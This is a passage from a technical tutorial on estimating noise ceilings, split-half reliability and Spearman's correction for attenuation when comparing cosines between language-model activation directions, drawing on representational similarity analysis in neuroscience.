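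The Spearman-Brown step is unnecessary when each repeated estimate already uses the full sample size. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares matrices from different small language models, each rebuilt at full sample size with four random sampling seeds. The average correlation between rebuilds of one model is already its full-sample reliability, so the ceiling for two models is the square root of the product of their averages. With averages of 0.80 and 0.90, the ceiling is 0.85. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to these averages would give 0.92, the ceiling for samples twice as large as the study's.

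*A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* has noise on both sides for another reason. It predicts activity in the cerebellum from activity in the neocortex, and both recordings are noisy. The paper estimates the reliability of the cerebellar data and of the prediction by comparing two scanning sessions. The square root of the product of these two reliabilities is the correlation expected within a single session if the model were true. Doubling would be wrong here too, because each side of the comparison uses data from only one session.

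### The most a noisy estimate can be expected to reach

The highest cosine one can expect between a noisy estimate and any independently chosen direction is $\sqrt R$, so a cosine above $r$ or $R$ is not an anomaly. Many people find the square root puzzling at first because $r$ and $R$ already look like correlations or cosines.

Lee (2026), in *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient*, derives it for a neuron. Let $X$ be an image and $Y$ the neuron's firing rate, averaged over repeated presentations of that image. Write $s(X)$ for the reproducible part, the average over unlimited presentations. A prediction $g(X)$ depends only on the image and cannot follow the noise, so its covariance with $Y$ equals its covariance with $s$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that covariance is at most the product of the standard deviations of $g$ and $s$, and it reaches this value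 when $g$ is a rising linear function of $s$. Dividing by the standard deviations of $g$ and $Y$ gives

$$\max_g \operatorname{Corr}(g(X), Y) = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s(X))}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}}.$$

The fraction under the root is the reliability of $Y$.

A similar argument works for directions. Let $u$ be any unit vector that the researcher chooses without using the prompts behind $\hat v$. Then $\mathbb{E}[u \cdot \hat v] = u \cdot v$, which has a maximum of $\|v\|$ when $u$ points along $v$. The estimate has a typical length of $\sqrt{V+N}$, so the expected cosine is at most about $\|v\|/\sqrt{V+N} = \sqrt R$. A direction computed from the same prompts can exceed this limit because it can share the estimate's errors, as in the extreme case of $\hat v$ itself, which has a cosine of 1 with the estimate.

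Lee estimates this limit by inserting the correlation from each split into $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$ and averaging the results. For directions, it's safer to average the cosines first, because the formula has no real value for a split with a negative cosine. The order also changes the answer because the formula is nonlinear. Two splits with cosines of 0.4 and 0.8 give 0.866 if we average them first and 0.849 if we transform them first. The difference is usually much smaller, since cosines vary little from split to split in thousands of dimensions.

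A model's output matrix (also called the unembedding matrix) has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a token by the inner product of its row with the final activation. The rows are fixed weights, so directions computed from them have no sampling noise. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compares such a direction with a steering direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations for two tools that it can call. The comparison direction is the difference between two rows of the output matrix (after a rescaling), one for the first token of each tool's name. Random directions had an average cosine of 0.013 in this comparison, which gives the chance level. The ceiling is $\sqrt R$ for the steering direction, because only that direction is noisy.

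*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) takes the largest cosine between a steering vector and any row of the matrix. The estimate determines which row is used, so the comparison direction is no longer independent of the noise. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 100,000 random rows would have a cosine of roughly 0.07 by chance, which is small next to most ceilings but well above the chance level for one row.

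A direction estimated from very many prompts is almost as free of sampling noise as a fixed row. Scherbakov and colleagues estimated their vectors from 500 stories per side, which gave a reliability of about 0.994. Each vector should therefore have a cosine of about 0.997 with the direction that unlimited stories of the same kind would give.

The noise in a difference in means comes from the choice of prompts, so an estimated direction is noisy even if the model produces identical activations each time it runs on the same prompt. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* sets reliability to 1 for artificial networks because they respond identically each time, which is right for a claim about those networks and those images. For models that predict how authentic an image looks to people, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior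 in Deep Networks* (2026) instead uses the average correlation among the predictions of ten variants of a model as that model's reliability. It combines this with the reliability of the human ratings, as in limit (d).

Survey data give a clear example of a similarity above $r$. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tests how well language models predict the pattern of human answers across survey questions. On the ideology measure, two random halves of the human respondents correlated at only 0.35, but one fine-tuned model correlated at 0.47 on average with a half. The paper explains that this is possible because the prediction has no sampling noise of its own. A perfect prediction could be expected to reach $\sqrt{0.35}$, or 0.59, against half the respondents and 0.72 against all of them.

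### The same confusion in neuroscience

Neuroscientists use split-half reliability to judge how well a model predicts brain responses. Although they compute it as a correlation, it is the share of *variance* that a perfect model would explain. The highest correlation a model could reach is its square root. In *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, van Bree and colleagues (2025) systematically analyzed the literature and found that the most common interpretation was to treat the reliability itself as the maximum correlation. This sets the ceiling too low and makes models look closer to perfect than they are.

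For example, suppose the recordings have a reliability of 0.75 and a model's predictions correlate with them at 0.6. The model explains 0.36 of the total variance, which is 48% of the 0.75 that any model could explain. Its correlation is 69% of the maximum attainable correlation, 0.866. If 0.75 were mistaken for that maximum, the model would seem to reach 80% of it.

Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, describe the noise ceiling as the maximum accuracy their models can attain. They calculate it as the Spearman-Brown-corrected correlation between two halves of the scanning runs, and do not mention taking its square root. If accuracy means the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, that ceiling is too low. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations*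 divides a model's correlation by the corrected split-half correlation $R$, then squares the ratio to get a percentage of variance explained. This divides the squared model correlation by $R^2$ when it should be divided by $R$. In the example above, it would give 64% instead of 48%.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) measures how well various signals predict which problems a language model will solve more often after reinforcement learning. It correctly calculates the explained share as the squared correlation divided by $R$.

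Simulation also supports the square root. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) generated artificial brain recordings with a known true ceiling. When every trial contained the same signal, the estimate $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$ agreed with the true ceiling, except that it was biased upward when there were few trials and the ceiling was low.

The same mistake is easy to make with directions because the cosine between two equally good estimates equals $R$, which is a share of squared length. Each estimate contributes a factor of $\sqrt R$, so when one of the two has no noise, the cosine is $\sqrt R$ instead.

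### Dividing by the wrong number

The choice of ceiling matters even more when a researcher divides by it to get a corrected cosine. If she compares two equally reliable full-sample estimates and divides by $r$ instead of $R$, she inflates the result by

$$\frac{R}{r} = \frac{2}{1+r}.$$

In the invented case, $r$ is 0.6 and the factor is 1.25. The correct calculation gives $0.6/0.75 = 0.8$, so the two directions are about 37 degrees apart. Dividing by $r$ instead gives $0.6/0.6 = 1$, so the prompt and the steering vector would seem to do exactly the same thing. In general, dividing by $r$ gives a corrected cosine above 1 whenever the true cosine is above $(1+r)/2$. When $r = 0.2$, that threshold is 0.6.

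The error can be larger when one of the directions has no noise:

| Correct divisor | Divisor used | Inflation, $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.6$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | $r$ | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| $\sqrt R$ | $R$ | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| $\sqrt R$ | $r$ | 2.89 | 1.44 | 1.08 |

Dividing by $\sqrt R$ when the correct divisor is $R$ causes the opposite error. In the invented case, this would give $0.6/0.866 = 0.69$, making the directions look more different than they are.

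*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) shows the effect with real data. The paper compares how vision models and human brains represent street scenes, using tables of distances between the responses to each pair of images. The average table for the human participants had a split-half correlation of 0.578, so its reliability was 0.732. A vision model's table has no measurement noise, so the correct divisor is $\sqrt{0.732}$, or 0.856. Dividing by 0.856 raised one model's correlation with the human table from 0.390 to 0.456. Dividing by 0.732 would have given 0.533, and dividing by 0.578 would have given 0.675.

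A ceiling that's too low also misleads a researcher who compares a cosine with it and never divides. Varshney presents $1/(1+4/\kappa)$ as the agreement between two independent runs of the estimator. The derivation, however, splits the $n$ prompts per class into halves, so the formula gives limit (a). Two independent runs with $n$ prompts per class each would have an expected cosine of

$$R = \frac{1}{1+2/\kappa}.$$

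At layer 16 of the Qwen model, with 256 prompts per class, this ceiling is 0.997 instead of 0.994. The published cosine of 0.996 for a quantized model lies between the two.

That model, Llama-2-7B, is wider than the one Varshney measured, so its ceiling depends on how class separation changes with width. If the separation per coordinate stays the same, 0.996 is below the half-sample limit with more than about 400 prompts per class, or about 1,080 if the total separation stays the same instead. For the full-sample limit, the thresholds are about 200 and 540. These figures assume that the two copies are given separate prompts. If they are given the same prompts, the two estimates share much of their error and the ceiling is higher.

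Varshney's test has the same mismatch, but here it makes a change harder to detect. The refusal direction from 89 prompts per class had a cosine of 0.965 between the original Qwen model and a copy with 4-bit weights. Varshney compared this with a split-half agreement of 0.980 inside the 4-bit copy, which corresponds to a full-sample reliability of 0.990. Against the full-sample figure, the shortfall is about 0.025 instead of 0.016, which strengthens the conclusion that the direction rotated. But Varshney counts a change as real only if the cosine is at least 0.010 below the half-sample figure, so a cosine of 0.975 would have counted as noise.

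## Noise ceilings in representational similarity analysis and what carries over

In *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), brain researchers often use recordings from several people who saw the same stimuli to calculate an upper and a lower bound on the noise ceiling. A researcher who divides her prompts into several groups can calculate the same two bounds for a direction, though their meaning differs somewhat.

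### How RSA compares a model with brains

Suppose a volunteer looks at 92 photographs while a scanner records activity in one region of the brain. Each photograph produces an activity pattern, with one number for each voxel (a small cube of tissue). For every pair of photographs, the researcher calculates the distance between the two patterns, for instance as a Euclidean distance or as 1 minus their correlation. These distances form a square table called the *representational dissimilarity matrix* (RDM), with a row and a column for each photograph. The table is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so 92 photographs give 92 × 91 / 2 = 4,186 separate distances.

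She can make the same table from the activations of one layer of a vision network. To test the network as a model of the brain region, she correlates its 4,186 distances with each volunteer's and averages the correlations. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations, which require the model to predict only the order of the distances, because the scanner may not reflect distances linearly.

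Even the true model can't reach an average correlation of 1 with the volunteers' RDMs. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that noise distorts each volunteer's RDM and that the volunteers' brains also differ, so no single RDM can match all of them. The noise ceiling in RSA is the average correlation expected from the true model. If the best available model falls short of the ceiling, a better model is possible. If it reaches the ceiling and the ceiling is far below 1, only better data can reveal what is still wrong with the model.

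A simulation by Nili and colleagues shows that a model can reach the ceiling without being true. They created 92 patterns with a known RDM and added noise to simulate twelve volunteers. When they compared RDMs by Kendall's $\tau_A$, which depends on how many pairs of distances are in the same order in both RDMs, only the true model reached the ceiling. With Spearman's rank correlation, two models that only sorted the images into categories scored significantly higher than the true model and also reached the ceiling.

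### An upper and a lower bound

The true RDM is unknown, so Nili and colleagues use the average of the volunteers' RDMs instead, which they compute in two ways.

The upper bound is the mean correlation between each volunteer's RDM and the average RDM over all volunteers, including that volunteer. After suitable scaling, this average RDM has the highest possible mean correlation with the volunteers' RDMs, so no model can do better on these data. The true model will usually do worse, because the average contains some of each volunteer's own noise.

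The lower bound comes from correlating each volunteer's RDM with the average of the others' RDMs. That average contains none of the volunteer's own noise, but it is still a noisy estimate of the true RDM because the number of volunteers is limited. The correlation is therefore lower than the true model's would be.

Schütt and colleagues explain both bounds by imagining a model with a free parameter for every distance. It can produce any RDM, including the true one. The upper bound is the model's score on the same volunteers it was fitted to, which is too high because of overfitting. The lower bound is its cross-validated score, found by fitting the 4,186 parameters to all volunteers but one and testing them on the one left out. The true model has no parameters to fit, so its expected score lies between the two.

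### Groups of prompts in place of volunteers

To calculate these bounds for a direction, divide the contrast pairs into $k$ disjoint groups of equal size and estimate the direction in each. Group $i$ gives $\hat v_i = v + e_i$. Here $N$ stands for the expected squared length of one group's error, not of the full sample's. A candidate direction takes the place of the model, and its score is its average cosine with the $k$ estimates. If it is the true direction and has no noise of its own, its expected score is

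$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+N}}.$$

For the upper bound, Schütt and colleagues scale each estimate to length 1 before averaging. The average cosine of a unit vector $u$ with the estimates equals the inner product of $u$ with this average, so it is highest when $u$ points along the average. When the groups are equally noisy, the scaling hardly matters and we can use the plain mean. The mean contains the signal $v$ and one $k$-th of each group's error. Its inner product with $\hat v_i$ is therefore $V + N/k$ on average, and its expected squared length is also $V + N/k$. Dividing by the two lengths gives

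$$\text{upper} = \frac{V + N/k}{\sqrt{(V+N)(V+N/k)}} = \sqrt{\frac{V+N/k}{V+N}}.$$

For the lower bound, the mean of the other $k-1$ groups doesn't contain $e_i$, so its expected inner product with $\hat v_i$ is only $V$. Its expected squared length is $V + N/(k-1)$, and

$$\text{lower} = \frac{V}{\sqrt{(V+N)\left(V+\dfrac{N}{k-1}\right)}}.$$

With $V = N = 1$ and five groups, the lower bound is $1/\sqrt{2 \times 1.25} = 0.632$, the true ceiling is $1/\sqrt 2 = 0.707$, and the upper bound is $\sqrt{1.2/2} = 0.775$.

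Brain researchers can narrow the gap between the bounds by scanning more people, which leaves the ceiling where it is. With a fixed set of prompts, more groups also means smaller groups, so the ceiling falls. The table shows this for the prompts in the example, whose full average has a squared error of 0.2:

| Groups | $N$ | Lower bound | True ceiling | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.845 | 0.926 |
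| 5 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.707 | 0.775 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.522 | 0.577 | 0.632 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.406 | 0.447 | 0.490 |

With two groups, the lower bound is the split-half agreement $r$. Every row applies to the estimate from a single group. But if the researcher compares a candidate with the direction from all her prompts, the ceiling is $\sqrt{1/1.2}$, or 0.913, however many groups she used.

The bounds are also valid only if the candidate itself has no noise. Nili and colleagues warn against formally comparing candidates that noise affects to different degrees, such as a computational model and another brain region. Suppose a steering vector has exactly the right underlying direction but a reliability of 0.75. With five groups, its expected score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.75} = 0.61$, below the lower bound of 0.632. A researcher who treated it as noise-free would wrongly reject it.

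When the groups differ only by sampling, she can also estimate the ceiling directly. The average cosine between the estimates from two different groups is about $V/(V+N)$, and the ceiling is its square root. In the five-group example, the average cosine is 0.5, so the ceiling is 0.707. Unlike this estimate, the upper bound needs no assumption about the errors, because for any set of estimates, no single direction can have a higher average cosine with them than the mean of the scaled estimates has.

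Comparing a subset with a reference that contains it gives the upper bound, as in Braun's comparison of small subsets with all 500 pairs. For subsets of 100 pairs, $k = 5$ and $N = S/100$, and the upper bound becomes the formula given earlier for his cosines. With no signal, the upper bound is still $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.45, while the lower bound is zero. A dataset that just reaches a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs would reach 0.84 against a reference from the other 400 pairs. Leaving the subset out of the reference takes no extra work and makes it much easier to see when there is no direction to find.

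A leave-one-out reference can also be used to compare several directions at once. Schütt and colleagues did the equivalent with recordings from six visual areas of the mouse brain. They correlated each mouse's RDM for an area with the average RDM of the other mice, both for the same area and for the other five. The correlations were clearly highest for matching areas. A researcher with directions for several concepts could compare the honesty direction from one group of prompts with the mean honesty direction from the other groups, then with those groups' mean loyalty direction. If both means are equally reliable, noise lowers the two cosines by the same factor, so the honesty cosine is a fair reference for the loyalty cosine.

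### Where directions differ from RDMs

An RDM describes how the responses to many stimuli relate to one another, so two RDMs can be compared without matching the axes of the two systems. Schütt and colleagues point out that there is no need to work out which voxel corresponds to which unit of a network. A cosine between directions does require a common space, so comparing directions from two models of different widths requires some mapping between their activations.

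The price of this flexibility is that an RDM contains no information about orientation. If a system prompt adds the same vector $s$ to every activation, the difference between any two activations stays the same, because

$$(h_i + s) - (h_j + s) = h_i - h_j.$$

A table of Euclidean distances is then identical with and without the prompt, however large $s$ is, so a researcher can't use it to test whether a steering vector reproduces the shift under a formality prompt. Applying the same rotation to all the activations also leaves the distances unchanged, but it can reduce the cosine between a direction and its rotated version to zero.

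For a similar reason, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, used both RSA and regression to compare audio networks with brain scans of people listening to 165 short sounds. The regression fits a mapping from a network's features to each voxel's response. The two measures support different conclusions about what a network and a brain have in common, so the team checked that their findings held under both.

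The usual measures of similarity also differ. Pearson's correlation subtracts each vector's mean before comparing them, but the cosine does not. This matters for RDMs because their distances are normally positive, which raises the cosine between them even when their patterns disagree. For example, the distances (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.71 but a Pearson correlation of −1. Difference-in-means vectors have both positive and negative coordinates, so their cosines aren't raised in this way. Subtracting the mean coordinate from such a vector would remove its component along $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, which usually has no special meaning in activation space. Formulas for ceilings carry over from correlations to cosines if inner products and squared lengths replace covariances and variances, but a ceiling must use the same measure as the score it limits.

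RSA studies sample both people and stimuli, but the two bounds account only for the sampling of people. Schütt and colleagues tested how much the choice of stimuli matters by simulating pairs of models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli. Each simulated experiment used a small sample of those stimuli. Statistical tests that ignored the sampling of stimuli declared one model better far too often, and this error rate rose with the number of simulated people, reaching 60% with forty. Testing more questions with a single wording of the formality request would be the same mistake.

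### When the groups have different true directions

Volunteers have different brains, so their RDMs would differ even without noise. Directions estimated from random groups of prompts differ only because of sampling. Groups with different wordings, topics or languages are more like volunteers, because each may have its own true direction.

Maier and colleagues study how such differences affect estimates of the ceiling. They consider models that predict each voxel's response rather than RSA, but their algebra concerns averages of noisy vectors, so it applies to activation directions with few changes. A voxel's responses to a series of stimuli form a vector, and each *trial*, which may be a repetition or a different person, gives a noisy copy of it. The signal is the same in every trial in their *homogeneous regime* and changes from trial to trial in their *heterogeneous regime*.

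They compare the split-half method with four others. The *across-trial variance* method estimates the noise from how much responses to the same stimulus vary between trials. It then subtracts the noise remaining in the average response from the variance of that average to get the signal. The *leave-one-out* and *trial-to-mean* correlations correspond to the lower and upper bounds. *Leave-one-out prediction* fits a regression that predicts one trial from the recordings of all the others.

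| Estimator | Same signal in every trial | Signal differs between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half with Spearman-Brown | Correct if the number of trials is even and their noise is equal | Too low, by an amount that shrinks as $1/n$ |
| Across-trial variance | Correct | Too low, by an amount that shrinks as $1/n$ |
| Leave-one-out correlation | Approaches the ceiling from below | Too low even with unlimited trials |
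| Trial-to-mean correlation | Approaches the ceiling from above, unless the trial has less than half the average noise | Too low with many trials, so no longer an upper bound |
| Leave-one-out prediction | Too low with limited data | Too low with limited data, but can reach the ceiling |

The split-half and variance results are for the average over $n$ trials, and the others are for a single trial. "Correct" here means correct apart from errors that disappear with enough stimuli.

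Maier and colleagues confirmed these results on simulated data. In the simulations with differing signals, the trial-to-mean correlation fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more trials. They also applied the estimators to three sets of brain recordings, including scans of sixteen people watching the same television episode, and the estimates changed with the number of trials much as they had in the simulations. The true ceilings for real brain data remain unknown, because simulations with quite different ceilings can produce the same relationship between the estimates and the number of trials.

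For directions, let $\bar v$ be the average of the $k$ groups' true directions, and let $D$ be their average squared distance from $\bar v$. The reliability of the overall mean, and the value that both the split-half and the variance method give for it if the halves are about equally long, are

$$R = \frac{\|\bar v\|^2}{\|\bar v\|^2 + N/k}, \qquad R_{\text{est}} \approx \frac{\|\bar v\|^2 - D/(k-1)}{\|\bar v\|^2 + N/k}.$$

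Suppose the researcher tries five wordings of the formality request, with $\|\bar v\|^2 = 1$, $D = 0.4$ and $N = 0.5$. The ceiling for the mean of the five wordings is $\sqrt{1/1.1} = 0.953$, but the estimate is $\sqrt{0.9/1.1} = 0.905$. With twenty equally varied wordings, the ceiling is 0.988 and the estimate is 0.977.

Whether 0.905 is too low depends on the claim. Maier and colleagues treat the trials in the study as fixed, which corresponds to a claim about these five wordings. If the wordings are a random sample and the claim is about formality requests in general, the differences between them are sampling error. This error makes the mean direction of the five wordings longer, on average, than the direction common to all wordings. Subtracting $D/(k-1)$ removes exactly this excess on average, so the lower estimate is the right one for the general claim.

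Whether the trial-to-mean correlation fails as an upper bound also depends on what the researcher compares. Maier and colleagues note that RSA isn't affected, because it tests one predicted RDM against all the volunteers. Similarly, no single steering vector can have an average cosine with the five shifts above the upper bound, which is about 0.76 in this example. But if she builds a separate steering vector for each wording, a noise-free vector that exactly matches the true shift for its wording would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{1.4/1.9} = 0.86$ with the estimated shift, because the squared length of a single wording's true shift averages $1 + 0.4$. This can exceed 0.76 because that bound doesn't apply to vectors fitted to individual wordings.

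Leave-one-out prediction can avoid this problem because the regression can weight the other trials to best predict the held-out one. But the regression has many predictors and overfits when there are few stimuli. Researchers usually repeat the procedure with more trials each time and extrapolate with an exponential curve. According to Maier and colleagues, that curve levels off too soon, which may explain why published models often score above ceilings from this method.

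For averaged responses, they recommend the variance method in both regimes. When the signal differs between trials, they treat its result as a lower bound on the ceiling and recommend reporting a range for the model's score, from the raw score to the score divided by this lower bound, capped at 1. For a raw cosine of 0.6 between a noise-free candidate and the mean of the five wordings, the range would be 0.6 to 0.66. For single trials with differing signals, they recommend the highest of the leave-one-out estimates, as long as the researcher chooses the estimator on separate data, because otherwise she would tend to pick one that is high by luck.

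### Reliability from the variance, without splitting

The variance method has a simple counterpart for a difference in means. The squared length of $\hat v$ is on average $V + S/n$, and the researcher can estimate $S$, the summed variance of a single pair's difference, from the scatter of the pairs around their mean:

$$\hat S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\Delta_i - \hat v\|^2 .$$

Subtracting the estimated error from the squared length leaves an estimate of the signal, so

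$$\hat R = \frac{\|\hat v\|^2 - \hat S/n}{\|\hat v\|^2} = 1 - \frac{\hat S}{n\,\|\hat v\|^2}.$$

This is already the reliability of the full sample, so it needs no Spearman-Brown step. Varshney's correction to the distance between class means subtracts the same kind of error term. At layer 16 of the Qwen model, the correction lowers the squared distance from 3,774 to 3,762 (in units of $\sigma^2$). This gives a reliability of 0.997, the same as the full-sample ceiling calculated earlier.

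A further simplification needs only the lengths of the differences. Let $q$ be the average squared length of the $\Delta_i$, divided by the squared length of their mean. Then

$$\hat R = \frac{n-q}{n-1}.$$

If all the pairs give the same difference, $q$ is 1 and the reliability is 1. If the differences are pure noise, averaging divides the squared length by about $n$, so $q$ is close to $n$ and the reliability is close to zero and, like a split-half cosine, can come out negative. In the formality prompt example, a reliability of 0.75 with fifty pairs corresponds to a $q$ of 13.25, so single differences are typically about 3.6 times as long as their average. In Braun's least steerable datasets, this length ratio averaged more than 4, so $q$ was above 16 and a direction from 500 pairs had a reliability of at most about 0.97.

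Splitting and subtracting the variance use the same information. Expanding the squares shows that

$$\|\hat v\|^2 - \frac{\hat S}{n} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j .$$

As shown earlier, the right-hand side also equals the inner product between the two halves, averaged over all equal splits. The variance method therefore computes in one step the value that averaging over more and more splits would approach.

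The two methods can still differ slightly because the Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the estimates from the two halves of a split are equally long. When they aren't, the formula gives a slightly higher reliability than the variance method does for any split with a positive cosine. The order of averaging also matters. Maier and colleagues recommend applying $2r/(1+r)$ to each split, then averaging, and taking the square root last. In the earlier example, with cosines of 0.4 and 0.8, this gives a ceiling of 0.854, compared with 0.866 from averaging the cosines first. Their order is closer to the variance method because, when the halves are equally long, each split's result is its inner product divided by the same number, $\|\hat v\|^2$.

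Maier and colleagues also prefer the variance method when the number of trials is odd. The method would suit the fifteen topics of Said and colleagues, which don't divide into equal halves. The researcher would average the four pairs in each topic and use the fifteen topic averages as the $\Delta_i$, so that differences between topics count as noise. Dividing by $n-1$ rather than $n$ is important with so few units, because dividing by $n$ would give pure noise a reliability of about 1/15 and a ceiling of 0.26, when both should be zero.

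When the prompts are not paired, the error to subtract is $\hat S_+/n_+ + \hat S_-/n_-$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and $\hat S_+$ and $\hat S_-$ are the summed variances within each class. The classes can differ in size and in amount of noise.

The variance method works only when the direction is an average of independent units. A linear probe's weights are not an average, so their noise has no such simple formula. The researcher still has to split the data and train a probe on each half.

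## Spearman's correction for attenuation, premise by premise

Dividing an observed cosine by its noise ceiling gives a *corrected cosine*, which estimates the cosine the two directions would have with unlimited prompts. In the formality example, the correction raised 0.6 to 0.8. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the correction's assumptions, some of which activation data meet more easily than mental tests do.

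### Spearman's argument

In *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, Spearman (1904) wanted to express how closely two things correspond as a plain number, instead of using words such as "large" and "small" or complicated tables. The correlation coefficient already did this, but accidental errors of measurement made it too low. According to the PMC Lab, a personality research group, the paper introduced the idea of reliability.

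Suppose a hundred pupils take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test. Each score is the pupil's true level plus a random error, such as a lucky guess. The errors are unrelated to the pupils' true levels, and a pupil's errors on the two tests are unrelated to each other. On average, the errors therefore add nothing to the covariance between the scores, but they widen the spread of each set. The correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads, so it falls. If the true levels correlate at 0.5, and true differences make up 64% of the variance in vocabulary scores and 81% in arithmetic scores, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.64 × √0.81 = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

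Giving each test twice makes it possible to undo this. The two sets of vocabulary scores have only the true levels in common, so they correlate at 0.64, and the two sets of arithmetic scores correlate at 0.81. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.36 by $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.81}$, or 0.72, recovers the true correlation of 0.5.

The statistician Udny Yule later found a shorter proof, which takes only a few lines in his textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two measurements of $x$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ two measurements of $y$. Assume that among the true values and all the errors, only the true $x$ and the true $y$ correlate. Then the covariance of $x_1$ and $y_1$ equals that of the true values, and the covariance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ equals the true variance of $x$. The textbook gives Spearman's original formula as

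$$\rho_{xy} = \frac{\left(r_{x_1y_1}\, r_{x_1y_2}\, r_{x_2y_1}\, r_{x_2y_2}\right)^{1/4}}{\left(r_{x_1x_2}\, r_{y_1y_2}\right)^{1/2}} .$$

Yule also points out that more observations do not reduce the attenuation. Testing 10,000 pupils would give a more precise estimate of 0.36, not a number closer to 0.5. Longer tests would help, because each pupil's score would then contain less error. With directions, the coordinates correspond to the pupils and the prompts to the test questions. A wider model with the same signal and noise in every coordinate makes the cosine vary less, but raising the cosine requires more prompts.

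### The same argument for directions

Let $a = v_A + e_A$ and $b = v_B + e_B$ be two full-sample estimates, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the true directions. The previous derivation of the ceiling set this angle to zero. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[a \cdot b] = v_A \cdot v_B = \sqrt{V_A V_B}\,\cos\theta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|a\|^2 = V_A + N_A = \frac{V_A}{R_A},$$

and likewise for $b$. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives

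$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(a,b)] \approx \cos\theta\,\sqrt{R_A R_B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \widehat{\cos\theta} = \frac{\cos(a,b)}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}} .$$

Noise multiplies the cosine by a positive factor below one, so it pulls negative cosines towards zero as well. With both reliabilities at 0.75, a true cosine of −0.8 appears as −0.6. If the true directions are at right angles, the expected cosine is zero at any noise level, and the correction does not change it.

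The derivation, together with the way researchers estimate $R$, needs five premises:

1. The errors average to zero.
2. The errors are unrelated to the signal, so that products such as $v_A \cdot e_B$ average to zero.
3. The errors of the two directions are independent of each other, so that $e_A \cdot e_B$ averages to zero.
4. The two halves of each set of prompts estimate the same direction with equal noise.
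5. The effective dimension is high enough for a ratio of averages to stand in for the average of a ratio.

### Errors with a systematic part

For a plain average of randomly chosen pairs, the errors average to zero by the definition of $v$. Other procedures can break this premise. If the researcher discards pairs for which the model's tone hardly changed, the average of the remaining pairs no longer estimates the average over all pairs. If she uses a regularised probe, its weights from fifty prompts can differ systematically from the weights that unlimited prompts would give.

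An error or unwanted prompt feature that recurs in every sample appears in both halves, so it counts as signal in split-half agreement and the correction doesn't remove it. Suppose the system prompt and the steering vector have exactly the same effect $v$, of length 1, but the formal sentences used to build the steering vector are also longer than the casual ones, which adds a constant vector of length 0.5 at right angles to $v$. The corrected cosine then settles at $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.89$, however many sentences she collects. An unwanted feature can also raise the cosine. If the two effects are at right angles but both sets of prompts add the same length vector, the corrected cosine settles at 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. In both cases the correction gives the right cosine between the directions the prompts produce, but it doesn't show whether the prompts isolate formality.

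In psychology, it is a substantive assumption that errors are uncorrelated with the signal. If the best pupils reach the top of the scale, for instance, their errors can only be downward. For directions, the assumption holds whenever the errors average to zero, because $v$ is a fixed vector and so $\mathbb{E}[v \cdot e] = v \cdot \mathbb{E}[e] = 0$. This remains true when some prompts move the model further along $v$ than others do. That variation produces errors parallel to $v$, but they average to zero and only add to $N$. Shrinking an estimate by a constant factor is also harmless, since the cosine does not depend on length.

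Selecting pairs by how well they fit makes $r$ too high. If the researcher keeps only the pairs whose differences agree best with the direction from the whole set, those differences all point partly along that direction, even when $v$ is zero and the direction is pure noise. The two halves then agree because of the selection. She can avoid this by selecting on prompts that she doesn't use afterwards, as Said and colleagues did with their layers.

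### Errors that the two directions have in common

Activation studies most easily break the premise that the errors of the two directions are independent, because it's convenient to reuse prompts. Suppose a researcher estimates a formality direction and a politeness direction by subtracting the same average over $n_0$ neutral prompts from two other averages. The error in the neutral average enters both directions, so $e_A \cdot e_B$ averages $S_0/n_0$ instead of zero, where $S_0$ is the variance of a single neutral activation summed over coordinates. Shared questions, topics or writers can also correlate the errors. Dividing by the ceiling then enlarges this spurious part of the cosine along with the real part, and may lift the result above 1.

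The simplest way to avoid shared error is to use separate prompts and separate baselines for the two directions. When the directions have to share topics, a researcher can test for shared error. She divides the topics into two halves and uses the same division for both directions, which gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ for one and $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the other. The differences $a_1 - a_2$ and $b_1 - b_2$ contain only error, so their inner product should average zero over many divisions. A clearly positive average indicates shared error. If she subtracts the same neutral average from both halves, the test can't detect that average's error, because it cancels in $a_1 - a_2$.

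### Whether the halves measure the same thing

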